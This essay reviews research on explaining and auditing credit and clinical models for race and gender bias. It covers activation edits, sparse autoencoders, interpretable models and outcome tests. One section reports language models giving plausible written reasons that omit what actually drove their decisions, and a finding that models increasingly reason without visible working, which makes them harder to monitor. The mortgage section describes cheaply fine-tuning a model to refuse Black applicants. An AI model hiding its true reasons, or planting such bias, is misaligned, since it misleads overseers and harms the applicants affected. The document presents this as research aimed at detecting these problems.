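The same formula also works on input variables. *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models* (Adebayo and Kagal, 2015) tested a model's dependence on gender by removing the part of every other variable that lay along gender, then measuring how much the model's performance changed. Using data on 400,000 customers of a European bank, the paper found that the bank's credit limits depended little on gender.

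### Race inside a mortgage model

The mortgage audit *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* shows that a model can encode a protected attribute but hardly rely on it when making decisions. The researchers gave Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The model approved 27.13% of applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. It made different decisions within only 22 pairs, favoring each group almost equally often.

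Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' states grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Even in the late layers, it was only around 1% of the size of the state. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the states of 32 approved applicants with White names, pushing those states towards the pattern for Black names. In some middle layers, this reversed almost every approval. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect.

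The intervention mostly turned approvals into refusals. Pushing refused applicants in either direction produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese model, the intervention worked best on approved applicants with Black names instead, and in Llama-3.1-8B it did not reliably reverse decisions.

The researchers conclude that auditing outputs is not enough. But their experiment shows that the model could be made to use race, not that it was already doing so, because no real applicant produces a difference 40 times its normal size. The nearly identical approval rates are better evidence of whether race affected a lender's refusals last month. The internal difference matters more for what might happen after the lender changes the model. The researchers made the model refuse applicants with Black names by training 5,888 added parameters on 500 pairs of applications, using less than a dollar's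 worth of computing. But they did this deliberately, and they did not test whether a model that encoded less about race would have been harder to change in this way.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied models that did rely on race and gender. They gave language models real CVs with varied names and asked whether to interview the candidates. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts, these instructions worked, and the racial gap in interview rates stayed below about 2 percentage points in the four open models tested.

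The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed these gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought bias back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps remained about as large after they deleted it.

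For the open models, they tried editing the internal state. They found directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial examples, so an employer using this method would not need to collect its own candidates' race. Instead of removing each direction completely, they set everyone's reading to the midpoint between the two groups:

h' = h − (h·v − b)v

where b is the midpoint. If one group's average reading is 5 and the other's is 1, the edit gives everyone a 3. Complete removal would give everyone a 0, which might be unlike anything the model had met in training. In early trials, complete removal left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

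Applying the midpoint edit at every layer and every word reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The loss in general performance varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
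| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

In settings where the models had been unbiased, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. These losses are small except for Gemma-3 12B, but neither measure shows whether the edited models chose better or worse employees.

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether race could still affect the models' decisions through a proxy. They removed the names from the CVs and added membership of an alumni group from either Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The unedited models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this gap, even though the researchers had built it without using colleges. This suggests that the models represented race in a similar way whether it was indicated by a name or a college. But the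 test covered only one fairly obvious proxy, and a lending model might spread the same information across hundreds of variables.

Telling a model to ignore race is a poor substitute for removing information about race. According to *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), such instructions only partly reduced race and gender biases. They also moved a model's answers further from those it gave without information about race or gender.

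### When an edit fails to carry over

Smaller models gave less encouraging results. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested Gemma 2B on invented university applications. The model admitted 62% of White applicants and just under 50% of Black applicants. To find the part of the model's internal state that carried race into the decision, the researchers swapped parts of the state between applicants until the decisions changed as they would have if the names had been swapped. At the best layer, swapping a 500-dimensional part of the 2,048-dimensional state had the same effect as swapping names in up to 85% of cases.

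Averaging this part across races cut a measure of racial disparity by 57% in admissions and 38% in a similar hiring task. Removing it completely cut the disparity in admissions by 81%, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. An audit that measured only the gap between groups would miss this failure, because rejecting everyone produces no disparity. Removing 500 dimensions at random also made the model reject everyone in both tasks, which suggests that the damage came partly from deleting so much of the state, not just from deleting race.

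The edit's effect also depended on how the researchers formatted the applications. When they put the same facts in a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging reduced the overall acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. An edit learned from admissions did transfer to hiring, where it reduced disparity by 63%. Karvonen and Marks's method transferred better, but they used larger models, single directions and a gentler edit, so it is hard to say why. A lender would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed its model or its application form.

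Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, examined whether models store proxies for race in the same place as race itself. They trained separate probes on clinical notes that stated a patient's race and on notes that only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. The two kinds of probe identified partly different units. The units for stated race tended to respond to words such as "African" or "Asian", and the units for hints to words such as "Haiti" or "Moscow".

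The researchers then asked three models to guess patients' race from the hints alone. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing the activity of the units tied to explicit racial terms eliminated each model's most common mistake, but reversing the units tied to countries and languages left some of those mistakes in place. Reversing the activity too strongly made the models less usable. At the highest setting, Qwen2.5-7B gave no valid answer in 63% of the cases tested.

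An auditor who removed only the units for explicit racial terms could therefore miss some that respond to proxies. The problem might be worse in lending, because a lending model can refuse an applicant based on postcode without using racial terms, whereas the model in this experiment had to name the patient's race.

### Race and gender in clinical models

Some attributes are easier to find than others. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues asked the open model OLMo-7B to write short descriptions of patients with particular diseases. Women made up 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients it described, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers then copied internal values from the sentence "The patient is Male" into one middle layer and amplified them. After this change, every patient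 the model described was a man, with little effect on the quality of the text.

Values copied from the words "prostate cancer" worked just as well, although those words don't state the patient's gender. The same values changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. The model had evidently derived maleness from the disease and stored it in a form that it could use elsewhere.

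Race was more spread out than gender, affecting both early and middle layers. Changing one layer had less effect for race, but changing several neighbouring layers together worked better.

Probes and directions require an investigator to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of features, which investigators can search for those that track race and then see what else activates them. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) does this with hospital discharge notes and two Gemma-2 models, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features.

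Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, but one feature in each model predicted whether the patient was Black or White, with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It responded to "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When the researchers amplified this feature and asked whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 in the larger.

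This is good evidence that the feature can affect predictions. An auditor might not have thought to test for the link with violence. Removing the feature also worked well when the models only had to invent patients. The table shows the percentage of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Unedited | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
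| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing race-related features worked badly on more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether they were at risk of a disease. When Ahsan and Wallace removed all seven such features they had found in the smaller model and all nine in the larger, the margin between "yes" and "no" changed by at most 2.9%. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced bias in four of five tasks, although it overcorrected in the cocaine task.

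One explanation is that race is mixed up with clinical information in realistic notes. An auditor would then have to decide whether the model was using a feature for high blood pressure in pregnancy as a medical fact or as a stand-in for race. Postcodes raise the same difficulty in lending.

Feature labels can also mislead. A public catalogue described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace had to relabel the features using medical text, and a lender would probably have to do the same with loan files. Failing to find a feature for race doesn't prove that a model ignores race. In the mortgage audit, a search of four layers of Gemma-3 with sparse autoencoders found no features for race, even though adding the difference between the groups had reversed the model's decisions. The paper suggests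 that the information was spread over many features or that the autoencoders' dictionaries were too small.

### Can a model's stated reasons be trusted?

Users can also ask a language model to explain its answer, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations are far easier to read than a list of internal values. But they are also text generated by the model, and may give a plausible justification that leaves out what changed the answer.

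In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "(A)", then asked new questions. The models often switched to "(A)" even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern.

Later tests found the same problem with race and gender. Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of commercial models in conditions where the models made biased interview decisions. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a reason. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, also never acknowledged either one in its reasoning about the 63 CVs for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had reversed its decision. In Ahsan and Wallace's experiment on belligerent patients, the researchers changed only the feature for race, yet none of the models' explanations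 cited race.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such omissions. One language model read sample applications and proposed attributes that might affect the decision. The researchers generated two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and compared the decisions of the model under test. They called an effect unverbalised if it was statistically significant and the model cited the attribute in at most 30% of the cases where it changed the decision. The table gives their results for seven models and up to 2,500 invented loan applications.

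| Applicants favoured | Models with an unverbalised effect | Increase in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| People with good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| People who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and gave the ratio of debt to income as the reason, but approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's good credit outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion played a part. The effect of good English also matters for discrimination, because fluency can be a proxy for national origin, which American lending law protects.

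The method misses some biases. It found 85% of the secret biases that the researchers planted in a model. It also counts an attribute as a reason whenever the model's output discusses its relevance, even to dismiss it. This particularly affects Grok 4.1 Fast, whose outputs mentioned applicants' demographics much more often than those of the other models. In loan decisions, its outputs tended to describe demographics as irrelevant, but that doesn't prove they had no effect.

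More capable models may leave even more out of their written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, partly because models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. A loan decision needs much less calculation than such a problem, so a model could easily reach one before writing any explanation.

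This creates a legal risk for lenders, because an American adverse action notice must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and a language model's persuasive explanation may not include them. Suppose a model rejects Lucie's loan application and writes that her debts are too high. Her bank can reduce the debts in her file and run the model again. If the model still rejects her, the debts cannot have been the whole explanation. If it approves her, the debts did matter, but her postcode may have mattered as well, and the bank will find that out only if it also changes the postcode.

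## Would simpler models or outcome tests make explanation unnecessary?

A lender that cannot trust explanations of its model might try to do without them by using a model simple enough to read, or by keeping the opaque model and testing whether its decisions treat groups fairly.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for such decisions instead of using opaque models and explaining them afterwards. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and the people relying on it can't tell which cases are wrong.

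Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones when the data form a table of meaningful variables, such as income or number of past arrests. Many people accept opaque models because they believe otherwise. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained more from reading the models to find and correct faults in the data than from choosing a different algorithm.

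Her main example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

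An algorithm found the three rules by minimising

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, training adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Premise 1 of the argument, that training rewards only performance, is therefore false for a model trained this way.

Rudin suggests two laws. The stricter one would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She doubts that companies will change without such a law, because they would struggle to charge for each prediction if the model were three rules that anyone could apply by hand.

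### A curve for each variable

A lender may want finer distinctions than three rules allow. An additive model can make them while keeping the variables separate. It learns a curve for each variable, reads one number off each curve and adds the numbers up:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(postcode default rate) + f₃(months at address)

Here p is the probability of repayment and β₀ is a constant. Logistic regression, the standard method in credit scoring, is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

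Suppose β₀ is 1.5 and an applicant's three numbers are −0.4, −0.5 and 0.2. The total is 0.8, which gives her a 69% chance of repaying. If her postcode had contributed nothing, the total would have been 1.3 and her chance would have been 79%. The lender doesn't need a separate method to work this out, because the model calculates its prediction from these same numbers.

An additive model misses effects that depend on two variables together. For example, a recent move might be a bad sign only for people with low incomes. Developers can add terms for a limited number of variable pairs and display each one as a coloured grid.

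In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used such a model to revisit the pneumonia project of the 1990s, which aimed to identify patients who could safely stay out of hospital. In that project, a readable model had exposed the misleading rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule arose because asthma patients received intensive care. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

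The team could have corrected the network for asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients. They chose logistic regression instead because they could not tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 curves for single features and 10 terms for pairs of features. The asthma rule appeared again, along with two similar ones. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to protect patients, probably because doctors had treated those patients sooner. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve.

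Deleting a variable's curve after training is safer than removing the variable from the data beforehand, because the other curves stay as they were. If developers remove asthma before training, related variables such as wheezing can take over some of its influence, as neighbourhood took over from race in the interest rate formula.

The additive models were also accurate. The table gives their AUC on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and boosted trees are opaque models that combine many decision trees.

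| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The asthma rule improves the pneumonia model's test score because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Deleting the rule would probably lower the score but make the model safer. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts that the unedited model is right for a health insurer but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

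The second task's data had thousands of variables. A doctor could check any one curve in a model that size but could not follow the whole calculation, so such a model is interpretable only in a weaker sense than the three rules are.

### Accuracy on loans, images and text

Many lenders already use readable models. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression became the industry's default by the 1990s and remains the default in regulated retail lending. The paper cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which models that combine many smaller ones gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, which could be worth a lot of money to a large lender.

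But plain logistic regression is a weak baseline. On the hospital readmission task, boosted trees scored 3.1 points higher than logistic regression, and an additive model without pairwise interactions closed 2.7 points of that gap.

How much accuracy a readable model gives up also depends on the data and the method. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tables of data using macro F1, an accuracy score that gives each possible outcome equal weight. On one table, logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, scored 0.815. On another they scored 0.358 and 0.974, but a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932. A lender that tried only one readable method could therefore badly overestimate how much accuracy it would lose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and found that additive models built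 from boosted trees were among the best at predicting quantities. That result applies only loosely to lending, where the model predicts whether or not someone will repay.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes the success of additive models on tables to the lack of spatial or sequential structure among the variables. Images and text have that structure. In an X-ray, the same pixel may show rib in one patient and lung in another, so fitting a separate curve to each pixel, as an additive model would, is useless. Rudin agrees that neural networks have a large advantage with images and that interpretability is harder to define there. She thinks developers can still build in some of it, for example with models that compare a new case with known ones.

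A lender that works from a table of variables could therefore avoid most opacity with a modest loss of accuracy. This would be much harder for a hospital that reads X-rays by machine or a lender that uses a language model to read applicants' letters.

### Proxies in a readable model

An interpretable model can still discriminate. One of the three rules for predicting arrests openly uses sex and age. Rudin reports that age and criminal history were correlated with race in all of her team's datasets, so the model could still discriminate by race if sex were removed. *FlagGAM* (2026) introduces an additive model made of readable rules and warns that the rules may reflect bias in the data.

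Someone who reads an additive model one curve at a time can also miss a proxy. Each curve might look like a small, reasonable adjustment for risk, even when several together separate the groups much better than any one does.

With a readable model, the lender can see which variables to investigate. But to learn whether postcode is standing in for race, it still has to compare repayment by group within each postcode, as in the example of the two towns.

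### Testing decisions instead of models

A lender could test its model's decisions without explaining how the model works. In a paired test, an investigator submits two applications that differ in only one attribute and compares the results, as Bowen and colleagues did with race. If the model never receives race, the two applications are identical, so the investigator has to guess which proxy for race matters and vary that instead.

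A lender can compare error rates among real applicants by counting, for each group, the good borrowers it refused and the approved borrowers who defaulted. It can also search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves its purposes about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of groups A and B, and 800 from A and 600 from B would repay.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
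|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |
| Loans made | 1,420 | 1,420 |
| Defaults | 210 | 210 |
| Approved in group A | 87% | 82% |
| Approved in group B | 55% | 60% |
| Approval gap | 32 points | 22 points |
| Good borrowers refused in group A | 5% | 10% |
| Good borrowers refused in group B | 25% | 18% |

The lender makes the same number of loans and has the same number of defaults with either model, so it has no obvious business reason to prefer Model 1. Even a perfect model would have an approval gap of 20 points, because the groups repay at different rates. The rest of the gap depends on how the model's mistakes are split between the groups. Model 2 shifts some of those mistakes from B to A, and the lender can find this out without understanding either model.

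A real lender would struggle to fill in the last two rows because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can only estimate this from similar people who did get loans.

### Searching for a fairer model

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested explanation tools on credit models, using American credit records from 2009 to 2017. The researchers also examined whether the tools help lenders find fairer models. Some tools identified variables that contributed to the gap between minority and other applicants. When the researchers gave both groups the same distribution of those variables, the gap shrank more than it did with variables chosen at random.

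Two of the proposed remedies dropped the variables that the tools had identified as sources of the gap. With boosted trees, one narrowed the gap but made the model much less accurate, and the other reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. Dropping variables probably worked poorly because many others in a credit file carry similar information, so the model can use them instead.

Automated searches worked better. One of them trained models to minimise

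prediction error + λ × gap between groups

Raising λ step by step produces a series of models, from the most accurate to the most equal. Another search combined this method with adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model if a second model can guess applicants' groups from its output. A third search tried many combinations of variables and settings without using protected data, and people measured the gaps between groups afterwards.

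These searches started from boosted-tree models that approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others. The fairest alternatives raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and other approvals by 2, 0 and 8. Unlike Model 2 in the table, these alternatives had a drawback, because they raised the rate of false approvals among minority applicants by 7, 8 and 16 points. A lender could choose a less extreme model from the same series, with a smaller increase in false approvals.

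The improvements also held on a second set of applicants, in which the minority share was about 30% instead of 20% and more people defaulted. This is encouraging, given that Yang and colleagues found that corrections made at one hospital often failed at others. But the researchers created the second set by changing the mix of applicants, which is probably a milder test than moving a model to a new hospital.

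This evidence weakens step 5 of the argument, at least where the aim is to reduce a disparity. A lender can reduce the disparity without knowing its cause, and in this study a correct account of the cause did not lead to a good remedy.

American law leaves it unclear who must search for fairer models. In *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), FinRegLab asked regulators for guidance on when lenders must look for them and whether lenders may use demographic data to build them. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After SFFA*, suggests that plaintiffs are best placed to produce a fairer alternative if they can get the data for testing. Since Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, these questions now matter mainly for mortgages and under state law.

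### Stress tests before use

*Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) argues that discrimination law should rely less on restricting inputs and more on testing outcomes. In a simulation based on Boston mortgage applications, removing race as an input left most of the difference in predicted default between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

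Inspecting the finished model was no more useful. Gillis and Spiess trained the same kind of model on ten samples from one population. It selected different variables each time, yet the predictions for each group looked similar in the samples they compared. A court that asked which variable caused the disparity would have got a different answer for each sample.

One proposal is that regulators test a lender's pricing rule before the lender uses it, much as they test whether a bank could survive a recession. The regulator would apply the rule to a population it chose and compare the prices each group would pay. If it used the same population for every lender, it could compare lenders fairly. If it kept the data secret, lenders could not adjust their rules just to pass.

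The choice of test population can determine the result of an outcome test. The lender that approved everyone in postcode 2 and nobody in postcode 1 had a 60-point gap between the two groups among its own applicants. The same rule would produce no gap in a test population with both groups spread evenly across the postcodes. Gillis and Spiess found a similar effect in their simulation, where a single rule gave the groups similar predictions in the more rural areas around Boston but quite different ones in the more urban Suffolk County.

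The regulator also has to decide which applicants to compare. Courts ask whether "similarly situated" people received different treatment. If "similarly situated" includes living in the same postcode, the regulator compares A with B within each postcode and finds no gap. If the regulator treats every variable in the model this way, no model can fail the test.

### When is a ban on complex models costly?

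Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, use economic theory to compare banning complex models with supervising them. They imagine a regulator that cannot take in a lender's whole model and sees only a summary, the linear formula in a few variables that best fits the model's predictions. The regulator sets the weights that this summary must have. The lender then chooses the most accurate model that complies, and remains free to decide everything the summary leaves out.

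The regulator could instead ban every model except straight-line formulas in a few variables. It would then control the whole model but lose accuracy. Let f_L be the model the lender would prefer, f_R the model the regulator would prefer, and s any formula simple enough for the regulator to understand. Supervision is better for the regulator than a ban when

min E[(f_L − f_R − s)²] < min E[(f_R − s)²]

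The left side is the part of their disagreement that even the best summary misses. The right side is what the regulator loses by replacing its preferred model with a simple one. A ban therefore makes sense when the disagreement is large and too complicated for a summary to capture, but is harmful when good predictions need a complex model and the disagreement is small or easy to describe.

The summary should also focus on the disagreement. Suppose an employer lets a manager's algorithm score job applicants on whether they have a degree and whether their CV has gaps. Half have a degree, and 30% have gaps. If both facts have equal weight, the degree explains more of the variation in scores (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), so a general explanation would report the degree. But if the employer worries that the algorithm disadvantages women, and gaps are more common among women, it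 needs to know how the algorithm treats gaps. Similarly, a regulator concerned about racial disparities should look at the variables that best predict race, even if others better predict repayment.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested the theory on about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees and 518 variables. The simple model and the summaries each used five variables. The table assumes that the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

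| Lender's model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unsupervised | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with a general explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

Both supervised models were more accurate than the simple one and had smaller gaps. The targeted explanation almost eliminated the gap but raised the error by about 10% over the unsupervised model, compared with 18% for the simple model.

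This is good evidence against a rule that allows only five-variable formulas, but much weaker evidence against Rudin's position, because a straight-line formula in five variables is far cruder than an additive model with a curve for every variable. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows as much about borrowers as the lender does, which few regulators do.

Even so, the result supports a narrower version of step 5. The regulator did better with some understanding of the model than with none, and understanding the part related to race helped it most.

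### What outcome tests miss

A lender that adopts Model 2 still refuses 110 people from group B who would have repaid, and the approval rates don't explain why any of them was refused. An American lender would still have to give them its principal reasons for refusing, and a European lender would still have to explain how it used their data.

Outcome tests can also miss disparities between groups that nobody thought to compare. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for loans. The lender approves 80 of the white women and 80 of the Black men, but only 20 from each of the other two groups. The approval rate is 50% for each race and 50% for each sex, so testing race and sex separately would show no disparity.

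A model that passes an outcome test today may fail when conditions change. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess give the example of a credit line secured on the borrower's home, which might be a good sign in a strong economy and a bad one in a downturn. A test on data from good years would not reveal this. Regulators could wait and judge lenders by actual defaults, but defaults take time to appear, and heavy losses may reflect bad luck rather than a bad model.

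Equal outcomes can also hide unlawful treatment. A lender could close its approval gap by setting a lower cut-off for group B, which would be disparate treatment. Gillis and Spiess describe a more sympathetic case, in which credit scores understate minority borrowers' reliability because rating agencies count loans from the kinds of lender they use more often less favourably. A model given each applicant's race could correct for this and reduce the disparity, but American credit rules forbid using race as an input.

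Some of these tests require data that lenders do not have. Comparing approval or error rates across racial groups requires knowing applicants' race, which American lenders generally have to collect only for mortgages. A paired test does not require this information, because the investigator invents the applications or edits existing ones. In a stress test, the regulator can supply a population whose race it knows, so the lender does not need the data, but the results do not show how the model treats the lender's own customers. To test that, the lender would have to estimate its customers' race from their names and addresses, as Blattner, Nelson and Spiess did.

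A lender may need less protected data to build a fairer model than to check it. When Blattner, Stark and colleagues withheld protected data for the second set of applicants, the automated searches still found good alternatives, although they did better with the data. But the researchers had to know which applicants belonged to a minority to measure how much the gap had narrowed.
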